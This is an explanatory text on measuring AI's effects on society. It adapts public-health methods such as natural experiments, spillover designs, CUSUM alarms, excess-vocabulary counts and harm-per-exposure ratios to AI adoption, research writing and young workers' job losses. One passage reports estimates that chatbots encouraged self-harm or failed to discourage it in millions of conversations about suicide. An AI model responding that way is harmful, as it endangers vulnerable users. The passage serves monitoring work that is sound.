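The Irish government banned the sale of bituminous coal in Dublin on 1 September 1990. In a 2002 paper in *The Lancet*, Luke Clancy, Dockery and colleagues compared the six years before the ban with the six years after. Black smoke fell by 70%. After adjustment for weather, epidemics and death rates in the rest of Ireland, deaths from causes other than injury fell by 5.7%, respiratory deaths by 15.5% and cardiovascular deaths by 10.3%. There were about 116 fewer respiratory deaths and 243 fewer cardiovascular deaths a year.

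Death rates were already falling when the ban began. *Long-term particulate matter exposure and mortality*, a review of European research, points out that mortality declined in several other European countries during the same years, so the ban might not have caused the decline in Dublin. Severe epidemics had also raised death rates in some winters before the ban, which made the later years look better.

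Even a slow trend can have a large effect on a before-and-after study. The middle of Clancy's first period was six years earlier than the middle of the second. If better medical care had reduced the death rate by just 1% a year, the average would have fallen by

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

without any ban. That is about as large as the whole reported fall in deaths. Clancy's team had tried to prevent this by adjusting for the rest of Ireland, but the adjustment works only if Dublin's underlying trend matched the trend elsewhere.

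In 2013, Dockery, Clancy and colleagues reexamined the question. They extended the study period from 12 years to 24, added the other Irish cities that had introduced bans, and used Midlands counties with no ban as a comparison. They found that much of the apparent benefit came from trends that were under way regardless of the ban. According to Brauer, the original study had probably overestimated the effect on total and cardiovascular mortality. The evidence for a fall in respiratory deaths remained stronger, and nobody disputed that the air had become much cleaner.

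Ireland extended the ban to more towns over the following three decades, which allowed researchers to use a stronger study design. *The effect of “smoky” coal bans on chronic lung disease* (Lyons, Mao and colleagues, 2023) used five rounds of a national survey of people aged 50 and over. Whether the ban was extended to a town between 2010 and 2018 depended largely on whether its population had passed 15,000. Lung disease had followed parallel trends in towns with and without the ban before it took effect, and the bans reduced the share of older people who reported a diagnosis by three to five percentage points. The researchers also found a reduction when they compared towns just above and below the threshold, which are likely to be similar in other ways.

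Staggered changes of this kind have a trap of their own. Suppose that a ban lowers a town's rate of illness by one point in its first year and by three points in its second. Town A introduces the ban in year one and town B in year two. Between those years, B's rate falls by one point and A's falls by a further two. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B will calculate

(−1) − (−2) = +1

and conclude that the ban made people ill. Until about 2020, the usual statistical method often made such comparisons without the analyst noticing. Lyons and colleagues used newer methods that avoid the problem. It is likely to matter for AI, because effects such as fading skills would presumably grow with time.

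### Bans, outages and rollouts of AI

AI has also had a few natural experiments. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Programmers elsewhere in Europe kept access, so they could serve as a comparison group.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for ways around internet blocks rose at the same time, as did use of Tor, a network that can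 hide a user's location. Programmers who evaded the block were still using ChatGPT, so the estimates after the first few days understate the effect of losing it. Lyons and colleagues had a similar worry about households that bought banned coal in neighboring towns.

As in Dublin, a larger study only partly supported the first estimate. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the quantity and quality of code written by more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. An average across both groups would hide these opposite effects.

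A fall in output during a ban is also ambiguous. Suppose an analyst wrote ten reports a month before she had AI and fifteen with it. If she writes ten during a ban, she has only lost a useful tool, but if she writes seven, she has also lost some of her skill. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only if they know how she performed before she started using AI.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, used such a record to study 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. When the assistant failed and agents had to work without its suggestions, those who had already used it still handled customers faster than they had before its introduction, so they had apparently learned from it. The result covers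 one kind of work over a fairly short time, and it would be risky to assume the same for radiologists or judges. But the design would have detected a loss of skill, and researchers could repeat it wherever an employer keeps records from before adoption. Hospitals that install diagnostic AI on different dates offer a similar opportunity.

Outages and short bans can show only what happens when people suddenly lose AI, not how AI changes a labor market over ten years, because employers don't redesign their graduate programs around a four-week interruption. Differences in law last longer. Parikh and colleagues point out that the European Union requires transparency for high-risk AI, that China requires companies to let people opt out of recommendation systems, and that many poorer countries have no AI-specific rules. They suggest using these differences, along with companies' changes to their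 safety filters, to estimate effects on health.

For this to work, a law must change exposure enough to have a measurable effect. Dockery describes an American study of areas that the EPA had declared in breach of its fine-particle standard in 2005. Corwin Zigler and colleagues matched 183 of these areas with 221 similar areas that had met the standard, covering 5.5 million older people. The designation lowered particle levels by an estimated 0.3 µg/m³, and the confidence interval included no change. The estimate for mortality, 1.3 fewer deaths per 1,000 people, was also compatible with no effect. Because the designation had barely cleaned the air, the study provides little evidence about whether fine particles kill. A comparison of countries with strict and lax AI laws could fail in the same way if people in both groups use the same products for the same purposes.

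The Health Effects Institute (HEI) therefore recommends checking each step between a policy and its effect. Its *HEI Accountability Research* gives the example of London's congestion charge, which reduced traffic in 2003 but did little for air quality, partly because the zone was small and the number of diesel taxis and buses had grown. It also describes an EPA program to replace old diesel school buses. The program had more applicants than money and allocated its funds at random, so researchers could make an unusually clean comparison between school districts that won funding and those that didn't. Attendance and achievement improved where districts replaced their buses. A government with too few AI tutoring licenses for every school could hold a similar lottery and, a few years later, compare how pupils at winning and losing schools do on tests taken without AI.

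### Spillover between groups

Random assignment does not help if one group's exposure affects the other group, which is called *spillover*, or interference. For example, Dockery reports that researchers in a trial in Guatemala gave woodstoves with chimneys to 269 households, while 265 others kept cooking over open fires. Fine particles in the kitchens fell by 96%, but children's exposure fell by only about half, and pneumonia by 21%. Children spend much of the day outside the kitchen, and the chimneys moved the smoke outdoors, where families in both groups breathed it.

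Spillover made the stoves' benefit look smaller than it might have been if the whole village had switched to clean fuel. In a labor market, spillover can make a benefit appear when there is none overall. For example, 1,000 graduates might compete for 250 jobs, with half of the graduates using AI to write their applications. If 150 of the 500 users find a job, compared with 100 of the 500 non-users, a researcher would conclude that AI raised the chance of finding work from 20% to 30%. But employers would have filled the same 250 jobs without AI, so the users' gains came entirely at the expense of the non-users.

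Researchers can measure spillover by varying the share of people who receive an intervention from place to place. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), a trial of job-search help for young French graduates. They randomly assigned 235 local areas to have 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of eligible job seekers offered help. They compared job seekers who received no help in areas where many others did with job seekers in areas where nobody received it. Part of the gain to those who received help came at the expense of those who did not.

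The same approach could separate personal from ambient exposure to AI. Return to the earlier example in which using AI costs a person one point on an unaided test, and universal adoption around them costs another three. Assume that the ambient loss is proportional to the share of people in the town who use AI, and that scores would otherwise average 100:

| Average score | Town with 20% users | Town with 80% users |
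|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| Users | 98.4 | 96.6 |
| Everyone | 99.2 | 96.8 |

Comparing users with non-users within either town gives the personal effect of one point. Non-users in the second town score 1.8 points lower than non-users in the first, and dividing that gap by the difference in use between the towns, 0.6, gives the ambient effect of three points. The town averages differ by 2.4 points, which divided by 0.6 gives the combined effect of four points. A national survey that ignored where people lived could not recover these figures. Real towns would also differ in wealth and schooling, so researchers would need to follow changes in each town or assign AI access at random.

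### Effects that reach every region

The calculation for the two towns works because each town's ambient loss comes only from AI use in that town. If half of that loss came from AI use across the whole country, for example through national news media or employers who recruit remotely, both towns would share that half equally, and comparing their averages would find a loss of 2.5 points instead of four. If all of the ambient loss were national, the comparison would find only one point, the same as comparing users with non-users. This is Rose's problem applied to regions, since comparing them cannot detect a loss they all share equally.

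Difference-in-differences is designed to subtract changes that happen in both places, because they usually come from something other than the intervention, such as the weather in Atlanta. When AI causes the shared change, the subtraction leaves part of the harm out of the estimate. Suppose employers in heavily exposed regions cut junior hiring by 8% after a new model appears, and employers in lightly exposed regions cut it by 5%. The estimated effect of AI is a fall of 3 percentage points, whether the common 5% came from high interest rates or from the model. The same problem arises when economists compare occupations instead of regions.

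Air pollution is mostly local, so a strike that reduces pollution in Utah has little effect on the air in Ohio. AI companies, however, often release a new model in most countries on the same day. To detect effects that every region shares, researchers have to compare the present with the past, using measurements that began before AI was widespread. They also have to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes over the same years. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, those changes include the recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates.

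## Building and reading surveillance indicators

A *surveillance indicator* is a quantity measured repeatedly in the same way, so that a departure from its expected course is noticeable. Researchers can compare the present with the years before AI only if someone collected data during those years. The national blood-lead surveys captured the effect of removing lead from gasoline because they began while leaded gasoline was still widely used. Unlike researchers running a study, the people who maintain an indicator must choose what to measure before they know whether anything is wrong, and decide how large a departure warrants investigation.

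### Exposure, early effect or final harm

Suppose that a health ministry worries that young radiologists who work with AI are not learning to read scans without it. The ministry could watch how much they use AI, how well they work alone, or how many patients suffer when they can't. Other harms involve the same choice:

| Indicator of | Fading skill in radiology | Fewer junior jobs | Advantage | Drawback |
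|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Share of scans read with AI | Share of employers using AI | Moves first, often cheap to collect | A rise may be harmless |
| Early effect | Failures on a test without AI | Junior hires per quarter | Moves while there is time to act | May not lead to lasting harm |
| Final harm | Cancers missed during AI outages | Earnings at age 35 | Closest to what people care about | Arrives late and has many other causes |

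An early effect is usually the best basis for an alarm. AI use could double without hurting anyone, and later harms can take decades to appear, as lung cancer deaths did after cigarettes became common. But someone has to show that the early effect matters, since trainees who fail a test at 27 may have caught up by 35. Indicators of AI use and later harm help explain an alarm. If test failures rise mainly in hospitals where AI use has risen, AI is a more likely cause than a change in medical schools.

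### Setting up the watch

Suppose the ministry chooses the test and 400 trainees take it every quarter. The ministry first has to define a failure by setting who takes the test, how difficult the scans are, which score counts as a pass, and how to treat absentees. If hospitals could choose which trainees to send, the failure rate might fall just because they didn't send the weakest.

The ministry then needs a baseline, ideally several years of results from before hospitals adopted AI. One national average may not be enough, because the same change can mean different things in different groups. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating and monitoring AI systems, gives the example of longer chatbot sessions, which might reflect healthy interest among adults but dependency among adolescents.

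The ministry has to use the baseline to forecast what would happen without the suspected harm. The simplest forecast is no change, but it can hide the harm. If better teaching had been cutting the failure rate by half a point a year, and AI canceled that improvement, the rate would stay at 10% while trainees fell further behind where they would otherwise have been. Extending the earlier trend avoids this mistake but can magnify errors in the data. If the trend is a straight line through only two yearly figures, a one-point error in the second figure becomes a three-point error in the forecast two years later.

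The next decision is the alarm threshold. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes three kinds of trigger for continuing harms with no clear beginning, which it calls "standing conditions". The triggers are a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, and the crossing of a fixed level. The ministry should set the threshold before the first results arrive, because afterward every hospital with a poor result will have a reason to argue that it was too low. It should also write down in advance who will investigate an alarm, how quickly, and what powers they will have.

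### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

Statisticians measured the deaths from London's 1952 fog by subtracting the expected number from the recorded number. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to words to estimate how many scientists were writing with large language models, which is hard to judge from any single text. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic.

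"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" used 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 to calculate the share containing each word in each year. For 26,657 words, it extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line to 2024, leaving 2023 out of the baseline because ChatGPT might already have affected it. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and the share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

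An excess shows that something changed, but not what, so Kobak and his coauthors repeated the calculation for earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. In 2021, during the pandemic, 190 words passed their threshold for an unusual excess, and in 2024, 454 did. Nearly all the 2021 words concerned subject matter, such as "respiratory", while 379 of the 2024 words were stylistic, mostly verbs and adjectives. A new disease or research topic would not explain the increased use of style words such as "showcasing" across many fields.

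To estimate how many abstracts AI had affected, the researchers counted those that contained at least one word from a chosen group. A group of 291 rare style words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common ones gave 13.4. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year. This is a minimum because the count left out AI-assisted abstracts that contained none of the chosen words.

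Three of the same research group later found that the minimum had been far too low. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use the word "these" to explain why. In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of the abstracts they studied, compared with an expected 33%. The excess is 17 points, but a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway, and they add nothing to the excess. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained "these", the AI-assisted share would have to be

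(0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%.

If some AI-assisted texts did not contain the word, their true share would be higher than this estimate, so the estimate is a minimum. The researchers then looked for groups of words so broad that almost every AI-assisted text would include at least one, which brings the minimum close to the true share. In simulated data, the method was accurate to within two percentage points. Applied to the full text of 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers, with 2018 to 2022 as the baseline, it estimated that 89% of papers published in December 2025 were AI-assisted.

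Neither study measured harm. Many authors may have wanted help with their English, since the estimate for 2025 was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compared health informatics papers with and without signs of AI assistance. The assisted papers covered a narrower range of topics, but they drew on more diverse earlier work and had a similar impact. Excess vocabulary therefore indicates exposure. The share of papers that cite nonexistent sources would come closer to indicating harm, and Holzwarth and her coauthors point to evidence that such citations have become more common.

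### Adding up small departures

The change in vocabulary was abrupt, but a gradual loss of skill could hide within ordinary variation for years. If 10% of the ministry's 400 trainees normally fail, it should expect 40 failures a round, with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6.

Suppose the true failure rate rises to 11.5%, or an average of 46 failures per round. An alarm that requires 52 failures, two standard deviations above the number expected before the rise, would miss the change in about four rounds out of five.

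A *cumulative-sum* alarm, or CUSUM, is better suited to small, lasting changes because it adds up departures from one round to the next:

new total = old total + observed − expected − allowance.

If the result is negative, the total returns to zero. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommends half the change that the user wants to detect, which here is 3 failures. The ministry might set the alarm to go off when the total exceeds 24, or four standard deviations. In this invented series, the true failure rate rises in round 4:

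| Round | Failures | Failures − 43 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 37 | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | 47 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 45 | +2 | 6 |
| 6 | 49 | +6 | 12 |
| 7 | 42 | −1 | 11 |
| 8 | 48 | +5 | 16 |
| 9 | 47 | +4 | 20 |
| 10 | 49 | +6 | 26 (alarm) |

No round comes near 52 failures, but the running total passes 24 in round 10. *Debate*, which discusses ways to monitor surgeons, explains that the total never goes below zero so that earlier good results cannot delay detection of a decline. Without this rule, the ministry's total would have been −10 after the first three rounds and only 16 by round 10.

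If results follow a bell curve, these settings would produce a false alarm about once in 340 rounds, or 85 years, and would detect a rise to 11.5% after about eight rounds on average. Raising the limit to 30 would make false alarms almost three times rarer, but detecting that rise would take about ten rounds on average.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used the method to track low Apgar scores, which indicate that a newborn is in poor condition, at a hospital in Bristol, England. From 2001 to 2004, the rate of low scores was 0.44%. Replaying the 2005 records one birth at a time, with separate charts for first-time mothers and others, produced four alarms. There were 27 low scores that year, ten more than expected. Staff who waited for incident reports might have missed the rise, because such reports are often incomplete, while a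 CUSUM chart includes every birth. But the researchers had deliberately chosen sensitive settings. By their own estimates of the false alarm rate, chance alone would have produced one or two alarms for a rise in a year with that many births.

### How many false alarms to expect

False alarms multiply when an agency watches many indicators, just as they do when a study makes many comparisons. Suppose it tests 20 independent indicators at the usual 5% threshold, and nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a round is

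1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the agency tests 20 indicators monthly, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, it should expect 20 × 12 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms a year. Splitting each indicator into five age groups, to avoid the misleading averages described above, would raise the number to 60.

Some surveillance systems are much larger. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) uses weekly counts of more than 2,000 diseases in England and Wales. At a 5% threshold, a system of that size would produce about 100 false alarms a week.

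The agency could use a stricter threshold. Testing each of the 20 indicators at 0.25% would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 5% a round, but the agency would also miss more real changes. In the radiology example, the chance of detecting the rise to 11.5% in a single round would fall from about 27% to 5%. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* found the same trade-off in simulated epidemics: the most sensitive methods produced too many false alarms to investigate, while the methods with few false alarms missed most outbreaks.

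Real indicators are rarely independent. A recession could reduce junior hiring, training budgets and local news coverage at once, and the resulting alarms might look like strong evidence that AI is causing harm. The agency could reduce this problem by including the state of the economy in its forecasts and by watching a few outcomes that AI should not affect.

England's system for monitoring hospital deaths includes a planned response to alarms. Since 2007, Imperial College London has run CUSUM charts of deaths for 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at each hospital trust, an organization that runs one or more hospitals. According to *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018), Imperial usually writes to the trust's chief executive after an alarm and always informs the national regulator, which can ask the trust to investigate. Trust staff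 then review patients' records and report back.

Each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* puts the number of trusts at about 135, which makes some 16,500 charts, so chance would account for roughly 16 alarms a year. The system produced about 90 a year, which suggests that most had some other cause, though not necessarily bad care. In the 154 cases that the regulator pursued between 2011 and 2013, trusts found care that they could improve in 69% and problems with the coding of diagnoses in 50%. In 25%, they thought that poor care might have affected patients' outcomes. The 69% is hard to interpret because the study did not include similar reviews at trusts without an alarm, and a careful reviewer can find room for improvement in most hospitals. The process was also slow, with a median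 of 15 weeks between a chart crossing the threshold and the letter to the trust.

### Separating harm from exposure

A count of harms can rise simply because more people use AI. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that reported harms could double because systems fail more often, because reporting or detection has improved, or because deployment has doubled. Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework to distinguish more dangerous systems from more widely used ones by estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods.

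An analyst begins with a SORT question, a version of the PICO question that specifies a subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. It takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" For driverless cars, the question is how many crashes occur per million miles driven on American public roads in a calendar year.

The analyst then looks for the best available evidence on both harm and exposure. Direct measurement from an authoritative source ranks highest, followed by an estimate that combines partial sources, such as a survey and a census, and then a range supplied by experts. The analyst abstains if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. Confidence in the final answer cannot exceed confidence in the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates.

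Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain or too flat to have a clear direction, the answer is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues gave that answer for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and for deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report their failures.

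The data on driverless cars are unusually good. Recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. The trajectory is therefore "mitigating", even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, 91% of the simulations produced the same classification.

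Their chatbot example is weaker. They estimated that American users had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, the estimates were 12 million and 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. But the researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the total by the rate of bad responses in OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, assuming that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. The apparent improvement thus comes entirely from one company's tests. It also concerns only what chatbots wrote, and the number of people who later hurt themselves could have changed differently. Only 59% of the simulations gave a result of "mitigating".

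The choice of denominator can also change the result. Santoro lists three options for AI in hospitals: every model output, every decision a clinician makes with AI advice, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. If 30 patients were harmed in a hospital with 300,000 outputs, 15,000 such decisions and 3,000 such encounters, the rate would be 0.01%, 0.2% or 1%. None of these rates would show whether AI caused the harm, because that requires a comparison with care that did not involve AI.

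The framework cannot be used for most structural harms because they produce no event to count. For example, researchers can estimate how many junior jobs never opened only by subtracting the jobs that did open from a forecast. Exposure is also hard to measure by counting uses when AI has changed a market for everyone in it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that harms too diffuse or private for individual reports require population surveys and company data, and that their method will not identify new mechanisms of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adds ways to correct for late reports and to separate sudden surges from the steady background of incidents, but it also starts from incident counts.

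### Changed definitions, missing baselines and targets

In November 2025 the US Census Bureau widened its business survey question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in "any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the measured adoption rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, although actual use had not surged. Firms could now report AI used in marketing or administration. The new wording would have set off an automatic alarm on this series.

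Differences between surveys can be even larger. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, 41% of people used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Joining two of these surveys into a single series would create a false trend. Composite measures, such as indices of AI power, have a similar problem when their compilers change the weights. Overlapping the old and new versions, as recommended earlier for exposure measures, would help here too.

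A missing baseline is harder to repair. Suppose that failures among trainees rose from 8% to 10% before the ministry held its first test, and then stayed there. The ministry would take 10% as normal, and its CUSUM total would stay near zero. Sometimes an archive can supply the missing years. Kobak and colleagues could go back to 2010 because a library had kept the abstracts, and the Stanford payroll dashboard can use past payroll records in the same way. Old examination papers could also help if today's students took them under the original conditions. Without such records, an indicator that starts now can reveal only further changes. Parikh and colleagues recommend that population health studies routinely measure AI exposure, as they already measure diet, physical activity and screen time.

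Even a good baseline loses value with time. Holzwarth and her coauthors warn that a forecast based on 2018 to 2022 becomes less reliable every year, because people may adopt words from AI in their own writing or deliberately avoid them.

In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified words such as "delve" and "intricate" as signs of AI writing, and some authors evidently started avoiding them. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) examined the abstracts of 1.29 million preprints, mostly in the sciences and mathematics, and found that the use of these words soon began to fall. The decline began in April, before the May release of the new OpenAI model that other researchers had credited for it. The use of "significant", a common word that arouses less suspicion, kept rising. Tracking only "delve" would have suggested that scientists were giving up AI.

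This problem is worse when people benefit from a good result, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. If the ministry ranked hospitals by their trainees' unaided scores, hospitals would coach trainees for the test, and scores could rise while everyday skill declined. The ministry could use new scans in every round and keep the results out of funding and promotion decisions. It could also have experts recheck a random sample of scans that trainees read without AI in their ordinary work, and investigate if those readings got worse while test scores held steady.

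## Detecting labor displacement

Labor displacement is easier to monitor than fading skill, because governments and payroll companies were counting jobs, hours and wages long before AI was widespread. But displacement includes hires that employers never make, which headline figures barely capture. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026. A rate that low can coexist with a serious loss of opportunity for one age group.

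### How unemployment rises without layoffs

Suppose that a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs each month, and a share *f* of unemployed people find one. The unemployment rate *u* settles where the two flows are equal:

s × (1 − u) = f × u, so u = s ÷ (s + f).

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month (*s*) and 25% of job seekers find one (*f*), unemployment settles at 1 ÷ 26 ≈ 3.8%. If *f* falls to 20%, unemployment settles at 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 4.8%, with about three-quarters of the rise coming within six months. In a labor force of one million, the full rise adds about 9,200 unemployed people. But the number of people who lose a job each month falls slightly, from 9,620 to 9,520, because fewer people are employed. The average job search grows from four months to five, but no job seeker can tell that AI lengthened theirs.

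The model leaves out people who have never worked. A graduate who cannot find a first job may become unemployed, stay at university or take work that needs no degree, and none of these outcomes involves a dismissal.

Layoff notices would miss all of this. In the example, they would show a small improvement, and U.S. federal law requires them only for large layoffs at larger employers. Unemployment insurance claims cover more people. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to follow AI-related job loss in California, and reports suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. But new graduates with no work history generally cannot claim benefits, so even a perfect count of claims would leave out the people most likely to be turned down for jobs.

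Company statements can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to blame AI for its later job cuts, and firms do not announce the vacancies they decided not to open. Business leaders disagree about the effect, and they cannot observe these missing vacancies at other companies. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI was not good enough before December 2025 to do the jobs that firms were cutting. It also quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips and who calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, was worried that 2026 graduates might face the highest unemployment in years.

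### The Stanford payroll study

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, whose clients employ more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mainly using the task-based scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

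They found no widespread displacement. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25 the picture was different. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three, so employment in the exposed occupations was below the level it would have reached by keeping pace:

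1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. By the same measure, the shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the study led with estimates of 13% and 16% from a different method, so comparing the old 13% with the new 19% exaggerates the change.

The 19% is a relative shortfall and does not mean that 19% of the jobs have gone. The two exposed groups employed about 57% of this age group at the start. Their decline took about six points off its total employment, growth in the other occupations gave back about four, and the total fell by only 1.9%. Movement between occupations can also widen the gap on its own. Take 100 young workers, 57 of them in exposed occupations, and suppose that four of the 57 switch to less exposed work. Exposed employment falls to 53 and other employment rises from 43 to 47. The relative shortfall is then

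1 − (53 ÷ 57) ÷ (47 ÷ 43) ≈ 15%,

although all 100 people still have jobs. Those four may have lost pay or prospects, which is a harm worth measuring, but it is a different harm from unemployment.

Hiring accounts for most of the divergence. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Hiring rates also fell, and a gap in hiring opened between exposed and less exposed young workers. This matches the pattern in the model, where *f* falls and *s* holds steady or falls.

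Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. For each standard deviation increase in automating use, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for ages 22 to 25, about 4 points lower for ages 26 to 30, and under 1 point lower for people over 50. Use that complements workers was not associated with a similar decline, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. The age gradient, the study's most direct evidence on mechanism, fits the idea that language models reproduce what textbooks teach more easily than what people learn on the job.

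### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

The researchers call their results descriptive and give three main reasons for caution, the largest of which concerns education. In a longer-running sample of firms, observed since 2018, young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. It isn't possible to tell from the payroll data which figure is more accurate. If something else has hurt graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But AI may be good at exactly the work that graduates do, and then the adjustment removes part of the effect, as adjusting for lost friendships would in the study of chatbots and depression.

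The second reason is that exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths. Exposed jobs did relatively well early in the pandemic, when people could do many of them from home. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by late 2022. A simple return to normal would not have produced the further 17-point decline.

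Finally, the firms are not a representative sample. They are larger than average, include too many manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants, and employ more people in exposed occupations. When the researchers repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap nearly vanished:

| Employment gap, most minus least exposed fifth, ages 22–25 | ADP payrolls | National survey |
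|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The survey's confidence interval for all sectors runs from −5.5 to +1.1 points, which excludes the payroll figure. Part of the disagreement may come from a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's respondents. Without weights, the survey estimate is −5 points. In white-collar services the two sources agree closely, so the decline there is unlikely to be specific to ADP's clients. For the economy as a whole, 19% is probably too high. Some of the missing jobs may also have moved to new, small firms that ADP covers poorly.

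Other administrative records show a similar pattern. According to the news site Silicon Canals, a US Census Bureau working paper from April 2026 grouped jobs by industry and state and found a sharp drop in hiring of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed groups. Early-career employment in those groups was 12% lower after ten quarters. In Sweden, Lodefalk (2026) compared occupations within the same employers and estimated a relative fall of 5.5% for ages 22 to 25 by early 2025, and a slight rise for the oldest workers. Sweden's full registers make this estimate a useful check on the American figure, though Swedish employers face different dismissal rules and the data end a year earlier.

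### Longer searches

Payroll records exclude people who are out of work, so researchers need other data to measure how quickly people find jobs. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) shows that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs at a faster pace.

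In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. They grouped people by how firmly they are attached to the labor market. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for those who are almost always employed, but by only 2 points for those who are unemployed more often. The first group also had the larger fall in past recessions, but the gap was never this large. The decline was greatest in occupations exposed to AI.

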